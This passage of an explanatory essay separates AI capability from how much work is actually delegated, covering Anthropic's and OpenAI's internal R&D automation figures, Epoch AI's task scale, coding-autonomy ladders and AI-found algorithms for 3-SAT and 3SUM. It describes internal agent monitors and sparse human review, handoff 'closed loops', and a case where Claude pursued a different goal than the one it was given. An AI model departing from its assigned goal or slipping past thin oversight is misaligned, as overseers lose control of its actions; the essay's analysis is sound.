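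New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in, which neither measure would show on its own. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, they moved from about Level 5, where the computer waits for approval, towards Level 6, where it goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

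Anthropic concluded that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It pointed to METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, far longer than the longest stretches of uninterrupted work. But as Anthropic acknowledged, the two durations measure different things, since METR's figure is based on how long tasks take humans. Many of the short stretches must also have been short jobs.

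The conclusion is still plausible, and it matches ExxonMobil's decision to run a system graded C4 for capability at autonomy level A3. To test it properly, researchers would have to rerun tasks on which people closely supervised an agent, this time without supervision, and see how many results got worse.

### Epoch AI's scale for AI research

Many forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing AI research by itself, because they expect that to speed up AI development dramatically. They have mostly extended trends in computing power or in METR's time horizons. The research group Epoch AI argues that such trends rely on what is easy to measure and leave out much of a researcher's job, such as running five projects at once with no clear standard for success.

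Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes to measure the work directly, one task at a time. O\*NET is a database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Economists use it to study automation, but its descriptions are too general for this purpose. For example, one task of a computer research scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything the scientist does.

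Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "run" category, for instance, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping finished models available to users. The researchers split a task when they thought AI would take over two parts of it at very different times. They then rated how far current AI automates each task.

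| Rating | What AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a text | The same work as before |
| 2 | Real improvements in speed or quality on parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and put the pieces together |
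| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The lower ratings mainly describe how useful the AI is, and the upper ones whether a person or the AI leads the work. Suppose a programmer's assistant makes such poor suggestions that it helps only with looking up commands. If the developers replace it with a better model that saves the programmer an hour a day, the rating rises from 1 to 2, even though the programmer still directs and reviews everything. A manager could move a task from 4 to 5 by no longer requiring human approval, without any improvement in the model.

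A rise in the average rating would therefore be ambiguous, like a step up on the combined ladders of AI progress. Brief but decisive help also gets a low rating. If a model suggests the one change that makes an experiment succeed, and the researcher does the rest by hand, the task would rate no higher than 2.

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and invites other researchers to improve them. It also warns that the list describes how people do research now. Future AI systems may never need to write a memo summarising their findings, for example, if they can share results with each other another way. AI could then take over research completely while some items on the list were still rated 0.

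### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, which also gives figures on agent oversight and computing power. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured.

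More than 90% of the work is at Level 3 or above, with 26% at Level 4 and none at Level 5, so more than 64% is at Level 3. This means that people still direct Claude closely and make the decisions themselves in most of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic produced the estimates by rating tasks described in its internal work records, including Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains. The company calls the index a prototype. Such records can show that an engineer made a general request and that Claude returned a finished experiment. They are less likely to show whether the engineer studied the result for two hours or glanced at it, since both might be recorded as an approval.

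Any such share also depends on how a company weights its tasks. Suppose a lab has only two tasks. Monitoring training runs takes staff 10 hours a week, and designing new models takes 30. If AI leads the monitoring, it leads half of the work by number of tasks but a quarter by staff hours. Staff may then need only two hours a week to supervise the monitoring. If the lab updated its weights to match, AI's share would fall to 2 hours in 32, or about 6%, because the handover had saved staff time.

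A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to come from small rating errors. Part of it almost certainly reflects better models, since a system has to be able to complete most of a task before it can lead it. But the share gives only a lower limit on what Claude can do. If Anthropic required close direction for every safety experiment, the share would fall without any loss of ability. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if AI developers agree to slow down.

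Work at Level 4 still needs supervision, and Anthropic's other figures suggest that software now does much of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor, which checked transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week, and people looked at about 50 of those.

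People also see transcripts and results beyond those 50. The monitors look for harmful behaviour, and the researcher who requested an experiment may read its results. Still, the figures mean that within the same company, a researcher may approve nearly every result of a task that Claude leads, while almost nobody looks at the thousands of steps that led to it.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check these numbers. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that other labs could produce the same index and have third parties validate it. Without shared rules for rating and weighting tasks, differences between two labs' results would partly reflect differences in their record-keeping.

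### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's framework differently. In a September 2026 report, it sorted its agents' work by phase of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents were doing more in every phase than in January but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In November, the company reported how often agents succeeded at different tasks, without rating who led them.

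OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November report, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
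| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The statement that "agents complete nearly half of these tasks" gives a success rate, which measures capability, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. An agent that can monitor 79% of training runs without help may still have an engineer watching every one, because an unnoticed fault could waste a great deal of money. An agent that succeeds at only 25% of coding tasks may lead most of that work if its users can test the code and tell it to try again. Coding would then score higher than monitoring on Anthropic's index, although OpenAI's success rate for monitoring is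 far higher.

Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in those choices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If researchers delegate 50 of each, the overall success rate is 50%. If they learn from experience and delegate 80 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks, it rises to 68%, though the agents are no better at either. But OpenAI also found in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more complex work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

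In October, each researcher at OpenAI ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's public prices. These figures measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends all night on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that finishes a job.

The best evidence about who led the research came from asking the researchers. Those working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex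 suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

The second researcher described a contribution that Epoch AI's scale would rate low. It would also be missing from a table of success rates, because nobody had asked Codex to come up with the idea. People may misremember who thought of what, and the groups were small, but neither transcripts nor success rates would have revealed this change.

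Usefulness also differs from task success. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have worked with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, even though agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Their colleagues complained that agents lacked "research taste" and that the agents' work needed close review before anyone built on it.

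### What an average can hide

OpenAI's overall success rate hides the difference between monitoring and coding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that Anthropic's average could hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, even if people take part in most of the company's work. The consequences would be more serious because AI would be improving AI in that line, from the first experiment to the final analysis, long before the company-wide share of AI-led work came near 100%.

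Suppose two labs each have ten lines of research with ten tasks per line, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, so both report 26%. In one lab, AI leads two or three tasks in every line, and a person directs the tasks in between. In the other, AI leads all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. A faulty result in the second lab could pass through ten tasks in a row without anyone directing the work closely.

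Whether this is likely depends on how AI-led tasks cluster. If each task had an independent 26% chance of being led by AI, the chance of AI leading all ten in a given line would be 0.26¹⁰, or about one in 700,000. But the chances are surely not independent. In some research, such as making code run faster on a particular chip, a computer can check the results at every stage, so a lab that trusts AI with one stage has good reason to trust it with the next. The OpenAI figures also make a cluster more plausible, because they show how uneven progress can be between tasks.

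Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report an automation level for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads all the work. The flag is the more valuable proposal, because even detailed figures for each category would not show which tasks belong to the same project. A California state agency has also recommended requiring companies to report automation levels.

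They call such a line of research a "closed loop", which is a little too strong for work at Level 4, where a person still approves the output of each task. The line could therefore include ten approvals. If each reviewer independently caught 39% of hidden errors, as in the 2026 programming experiment, an error from the first task would have less than a 1% chance of getting past all ten. In practice, later reviewers would see only results built on the error and might have no way to notice it. The loop would be effectively closed if only the first approval could catch the error.

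### An "automation rate" that measures capability

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) calls its score the automation rate, which is the most misleading name among these measures. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. The automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

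In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This is a large improvement on realistic work. Each project takes a freelancer many hours, so the index covers much more of a job than most tests do.

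The agent's 41.3% pass rate shows progress in capability. The freelancers had already finished the projects and been paid, and the evaluators did not record whether clients now hire fewer people, check the agent's work or let it send files directly to a customer. *Levels of AGI* also rates potential rather than deployment. An agent with this pass rate could do 41.3% of similar work acceptably, provided somebody can tell which projects those are.

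A client's decision depends on costs that the index doesn't include. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and trying an agent first costs $100, mostly for someone to check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, the expected cost of trying it first and hiring the freelancer only if it fails is

100 + (1 − *s*) × 600 dollars.

This is less than $600 when *s* is greater than one-sixth, or about 17%. With the best agent of October 2025, the expected cost would have been $685, so the client would have done better to hire the freelancer directly. When *s* is 21%, the expected cost is $574, and the $26 saved is hardly worth the trouble. At 41.3% it is about $452, so it makes sense to try the agent first even though it fails more than half the time.

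A modest improvement in capability can therefore lead to a sudden change in use if it raises the success rate enough to make trying the agent worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the client can recognise bad work. A client who can't judge architectural drawings might accept a failed project, or might keep paying an architect for that reason alone. The automation rate in the example would be 41.3% whether or not clients tried the agent first, but freelancers would lose about 41% of these projects if every client did and none if no client did.

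## 2024 to 2026: how public debate about AI confuses the two scales

Most people hear about figures like the Remote Labor Index's "automation rate" from someone who doesn't explain what the researchers counted. It is then easy to mistake a claim about what a system can do for one about what people have stopped doing, or the reverse. The mistake differs between claims about jobs, discoveries and laws, so it helps to examine real examples.

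### A share of code retold as a share of engineers

In the summer of 2026, a viral post said that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents" and attributed the statement to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the number to a report about code and found no primary source for the statement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, meaning the code added to the shared codebase that runs its products. In early 2025, before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The figure is a share of lines, according to a footnote. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental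 code.

A share of lines doesn't determine a share of people. Suppose a fraction *f* of engineers leave all their code to Claude and merge *k* times as much as colleagues who write by hand. Claude's share of the code is then

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If *k* is 8, a third of the engineers are enough to bring Claude's share to 80%. The share could also be 80% because every engineer lets Claude write four lines in five, in which case no separate group has "moved". The viral version would follow only if the engineers who used agents merged no more code than the others, which is unlikely because people use agents to get more done.

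The post also implied that the engineers' old work had disappeared. According to Anthropic, they now direct Claude and review what it writes. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers typically merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Other software generates some of that remainder, so these figures don't show how much code engineers still type. But engineers now have far more code to review, and Favaro and Clark name human review as a new bottleneck.

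Other versions left out different conditions. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) could be read to mean that Claude is mostly writing itself, but the figure covers the company's production code in general. State of AI describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then moments later said this was true only of some teams. Much of the coverage omitted the correction.

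The code share is not a good measure of capability either, since it also rises when managers encourage staff to use agents more. Favaro and Clark offer better evidence, reporting that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the engineer had not needed to correct the agent.

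Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Researchers found 129 moments when a staff member had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. In 64% of cases, a Claude judge given the session's outcome rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, above the human's choice. Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that Claude should direct the research. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

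Favaro and Clark infer automation from capability when they predict that people will stop writing code once AI's code is as good as theirs. Many of their colleagues think Claude's code is now roughly that good. The prediction is plausible for Anthropic, where the model is also faster and takes almost none of the engineer's time. Elsewhere, equal quality would not be enough if the model were expensive or if a customer's contract required a named engineer to write the code.

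### Ladders for software teams

In January 2026 Dan Shapiro, chief executive of the hardware company Glowforge, published a scale of levels for programming with AI. It became popular among developers, and Willison (2026) summarised it in *The Five Levels* as follows.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Write the code, with suggestions or snippets from a model |
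| 1 | Coding intern | Write everything important, and review all of the AI's minor code |
| 2 | Junior developer | Program together with the model and review every line |
| 3 | Developer | Review code full time, since AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Agree specifications and plans with agents, which do the work |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supply specifications, which a "black box" turns into software |

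The right-hand column is an automation scale, but names like "intern", "junior developer" and "developer" imply differences in skill. A reader may therefore think a team at Level 3 has a better model than a team at Level 1, when both could be using the same one.

Shapiro took the idea from the driving levels. A blog post also called *The Five Levels* quotes him saying that the driving levels gave people a common language for where things were and "where things were going". He had watched dozens of companies move through the tiers in order, and he thought the dark factory "will likely be our future". Shapiro was making a forecast, but other writers have turned it into a target. Nate's newsletter *The dark factory is real, most developers are getting slower* offers readers five prompts "to get from level 2 to 5".

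Any team can reach Level 5 by no longer reading its code. The ladder doesn't measure whether the software works, which is what matters. Willison visited a team at the software company StrongDM where nobody looks at the code that agents write. Its members, some with more than 20 years' experience, put their effort into tests, simulations of the systems their software connects to, and demonstrations that the software works. A careless team that ships unread code without any of this would also be at Level 5.

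After the StrongDM example, Nate says that Claude Code wrote 90% of its own code. Nobody reviews the code at StrongDM, whereas engineers at Anthropic do, but readers could easily take the two examples as reports of the same development. A 90% share of AI-written code is compatible with Shapiro's Levels 3, 4 and 5.

Grafham, in *Field Notes · AI Development*, warns readers not to confuse Shapiro's ladder with OpenAI's five stages, because Shapiro describes how a developer works with AI and OpenAI mostly describes how powerful the AI is. AGI Friday's *Levels of Autonomy* mixes automation with capability in its ladder for writing. At Level 4 a person only prompts the AI, and Level 5 is "the AGI of writing, with no human input needed at all". A spam website that generates and publishes articles on a timer already works without human input, and it would need something like AGI only if the articles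 also had to be good.

Scientists have their own scales, and the highest level means something different on each. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, the top level is an agent that runs experiments by itself while a researcher steers it, verifies the results and decides what to publish. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, reserves its top level, L4, for systems that complete ordinary research without needing people.

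Ratings of the same program can be far apart. The AI Scientist generates ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes papers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang used it as an example of their highest autonomy level, because its user only observes while it works. The survey *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2, the middle of five levels, because researchers still have to judge whether its papers are valid and new. Both ratings are correct, since the first describes the user's role while the program runs and the second takes into account the checking its papers need afterward. A headline that gave only one rating would mislead readers about the other part of the work. *AutoResearch AI* also warns that its levels are not "a universal ranking of scientific desirability".

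### Who made a mathematical discovery

One result from October 2026 looks like the work of an AI alone, and another from the same month looks like the work of an AI with people. Both concern problems that computer scientists had long used as standards of difficulty.

In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving up to three on-off switches, and must find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies them all. With *n* switches there are 2^*n* settings. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

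The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and researchers had suspected that no method could do substantially better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced the number of steps to about *n*^1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

| Stage | 3-SAT | 3SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the algorithm | Claude, in 14 million tokens (words or parts of words), with no human input | Claude, in 16 million tokens, with no human input |
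| Preparing the paper | Anthropic researchers, working with Claude on the presentation | The two authors, who simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, with some help from Claude |
| Writing the proof for Lean, a proof-checking program | Claude models | An Anthropic research model, after the authors had finished the paper |

The first row is almost the same for 3-SAT and 3SUM. Someone who calls 3-SAT the autonomous discovery and 3SUM the collaborative one is judging who made the discovery by what people did afterwards. The 3SUM paper is a collaboration, but its central algorithm came from a model working alone. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's work doesn't show that Claude needed their help. People may simplify a proof to understand it, and the two also found new consequences of the algorithm.

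Claude had even more freedom in the 3SUM case than the phrase "no human input" suggests. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic methods that rely on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, which led to the result. It therefore chose a different goal from the one it was given, as well as a method. This is welcome in mathematics, where a person can ignore an unwanted theorem, but it would be a failure of control in an agent with access to a payment system.

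The opposite mistake is to apply "no human input" to the whole project. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a Chinese news report, presented Claude's discovery of the 3-SAT algorithm with "zero human intervention" as even more chilling than two companies announcing the result on the same day. But people still had work to do after the search. OpenAI's model found a similar algorithm, and a team there spent ten days rewriting a first version that was "completely unreadable", according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). At Anthropic, checking had the least human involvement of any stage except the discovery itself. Claude models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI also compared it with the printed version.

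In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues proposed a clearer way to report such results. Their paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, suggested giving each result a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. The letter is H if the work is primarily human, C if people and AI collaborated, and A if the AI was essentially autonomous. The number runs from 0, for negligible novelty, through 2, for publishable research, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough.

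Their own system, Aletheia, shows why both grades are useful. It worked out certain constants in number theory for a paper and produced all of the paper's mathematical content. The group graded this A2, which means autonomous and publishable but not a major advance. A reader told only that AI had produced the mathematics without help might have imagined a much more important result.

Aletheia also attempted 700 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four by itself with answers that appeared to be new. It worked about as independently on the hundreds of problems where it produced nothing new, so its autonomy was a poor guide to its success. Only someone who knew the total could tell how selective the four examples were.

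Significance is also separate from usefulness. The 3SUM result improves the number of steps from *n*² to *n*^1.9992, which saves only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, even if each step takes no longer than before. It matters because it overturned an assumption behind many other results. By contrast, an AI might pursue mathematics that interests nobody else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) counts this as a form of autonomous discovery, in which the system follows its own idea of what is important and may produce work that people find uninteresting or already know.

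A single letter for a whole project still doesn't show who did what. The 3SUM algorithm, for example, would get an A and the paper a C. Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, uses separate labels for the writing and for how well people understand the result. It labels the paper's text as primarily AI-generated and says that humans understand "some parts" of the result. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that such labelling takes a lot of time and that the line between human and AI work is often unclear, since a person may have written the prompt or selected and corrected the answer.

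In the experimental sciences, people have confused skill with independence for longer. AlphaFold's skill with protein structures is superhuman, but scientists gave it the problem, the data and the measure of success. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "prediction alone is not scientific autonomy". King's robot Adam had much narrower abilities, yet in the 2000s it formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments, carried them out and revised its hypotheses from the results. AlphaFold therefore ranks far above Adam on capability but below it on how much of the scientific process it carries out.

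### Rules about capability and rules about control

Lawmakers and companies can limit what AI systems are able to do, or they can decide what people must keep control of. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed the first. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

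Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. A model's perplexity would be the same whether it only answered questions or ran a bank's payments. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

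The European Union's AI Act contains both types of rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough stand-in for capability. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, however simple the software. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

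Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, applies the idea of control to the model's own behaviour. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed the code would score lower on a test that rewarded finishing by any means, but Microsoft would count the lower score as a success.

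Neither type of rule can replace the other. A limit on capability does not stop a poor system from being given too much authority. Britain's Post Office, for example, prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the evidence of Horizon, a faulty accounting system with no artificial intelligence in it. Rules about oversight protect people only if the overseer can recognise a bad decision, which is the best argument for limiting capability even when the aim is control. If nobody can understand a system's reasoning, a law that requires a person to approve its decisions will provide little oversight. Altman and Brockman seem to have linked capability and control in this way, since they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

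### Completing a task and governing society

A public argument in November 2026 was about the scope of the decisions people might hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

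Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Newsweek reported that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Within its limits, the distinction is sound, because an automation level always belongs to a particular task. A driverless taxi makes life-critical decisions every time it approaches a crossing, but it does not decide the speed limit, whether taxis may enter a park, or who pays after a crash. People who infer from "AI should make this life-critical decision" that "AI should be in charge" move from a narrow task to a very broad one without justifying the move.

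But many narrow tasks can add up to something like government. Suppose a welfare office lets an AI system decide every claim. Parliament still writes the law, but the system decides what "unable to work" means in a million cases, and therefore how the state treats those people. Officials may also lose the experience they would need to disagree with it. Amodei's distinction is therefore most convincing where people set clear rules and can see when the system breaks them, as with traffic laws, and less convincing where the task is to interpret the rules. It also doesn't address the employees' reported view, which was about who should have authority in society and would remain controversial however capable the AI became.

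### How fast capability becomes delegation

Confusing the two scales would cause little harm if companies always handed over work as soon as a system could do it, because a system's capability level would then predict its automation level. Much of the disagreement about AI's near future is about how closely the two levels move together.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But hospitals have to rewrite procedures, insurers must price new risks, and staff need to learn what a system gets wrong. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which would keep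 people involved in much of the economy.

Others expect competition to shorten these delays. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and states that replace people with AI will outcompete those that don't, even if most people would prefer to keep their roles. Anthropic describes a similar pressure on AI developers. Favaro and Clark would welcome the option of a slowdown, but think a company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

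Amdahl's law, which Favaro and Clark cite, supports both views. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose a software project takes five days of writing and five of human review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half days.

| | Writing | Review | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
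|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days | 2 times |
| With AI | half a day | 5 days | 5.5 days | 11 times |

As long as the company keeps its reviewers, writing ten times faster makes the project less than twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast model could only halve the original ten days, because the review would remain. This fits the view of Kapoor and his co-authors that organisations set the pace. But faster writing also raises the speedup from dropping the review from a factor of 2 to a factor of 11, so a company that drops it can get far ahead of a more cautious rival.

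Which effect is stronger depends on what happens when the work is wrong. StrongDM could stop reading code because its tests catch many faults and it can repair software after release. Anthropic found that the automated reviewer it has added to its process would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, so the tool is useful but not enough on its own. A doctor's signature is harder to remove because the law requires it and harm to a patient can't always be undone. *AutoResearch AI* finds the same pattern in science, where automation has gone furthest in fields with results that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics, and less far in medicine or laboratory biology.

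Even experts in one field disagree about how long people will keep the remaining work. After the 3-SAT result, the news agency AFP interviewed three computer scientists who are helping to organise an independent review of it. In the interview, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi expects people to remain able to shape research. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the refuted hypothesis with Paturi, thinks AI will do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

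In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025), the economist David Autor and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, distinguish tools for automation from tools for collaboration. They argue that a tool that falls short of full automation usually makes a poor collaborator, which is a reason to doubt that delegation rises smoothly with capability. For example, a program built to replace a radiologist might give only a verdict, because nobody was supposed to need the reasons. If it is wrong too often to work alone, the hospital asks a radiologist to check it, but a verdict without reasons gives the radiologist almost nothing to check. A program with the same accuracy that marked suspicious areas and showed similar past cases could be far more useful.

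On this view, a system that can do 90% of a job may not be 90% of the way to replacing the worker, and it may not be a good assistant in the meantime either. A company may have to choose between building for replacement and building for cooperation before it knows how capable the system will become. If it builds for full automation and falls short, it can end up with worse results than a less ambitious tool would have produced.

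### Whether anyone has measured the confusion

No published study appears to have measured how often people mistake AI's capability for its automation level, or the reverse. The evidence consists of examples that writers such as those at State of AI pick out for being wrong, so it shows that the mistake occurs but not how common it is. The studies of drivers come closest, but they cover only cars.

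Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one random group the sentence "Claude wrote 80% of the code Anthropic merged" and another "80% of Anthropic's engineers have moved to agents". Both groups would estimate how many engineers still review code and how well Claude would do without them. If their answers were similar, either readers of the accurate sentence would be drawing the viral post's conclusion themselves, or readers of the false one would be discounting it. A third group that saw no figure would help distinguish between these explanations.

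The experiment would still not show why people repeat the wrong version. State of AI suggests that the code figure turned into a claim about staff because people find statistics about output dull and statistics about jobs threatening. Someone who changes "code" to "engineers" to attract readers may understand the difference.
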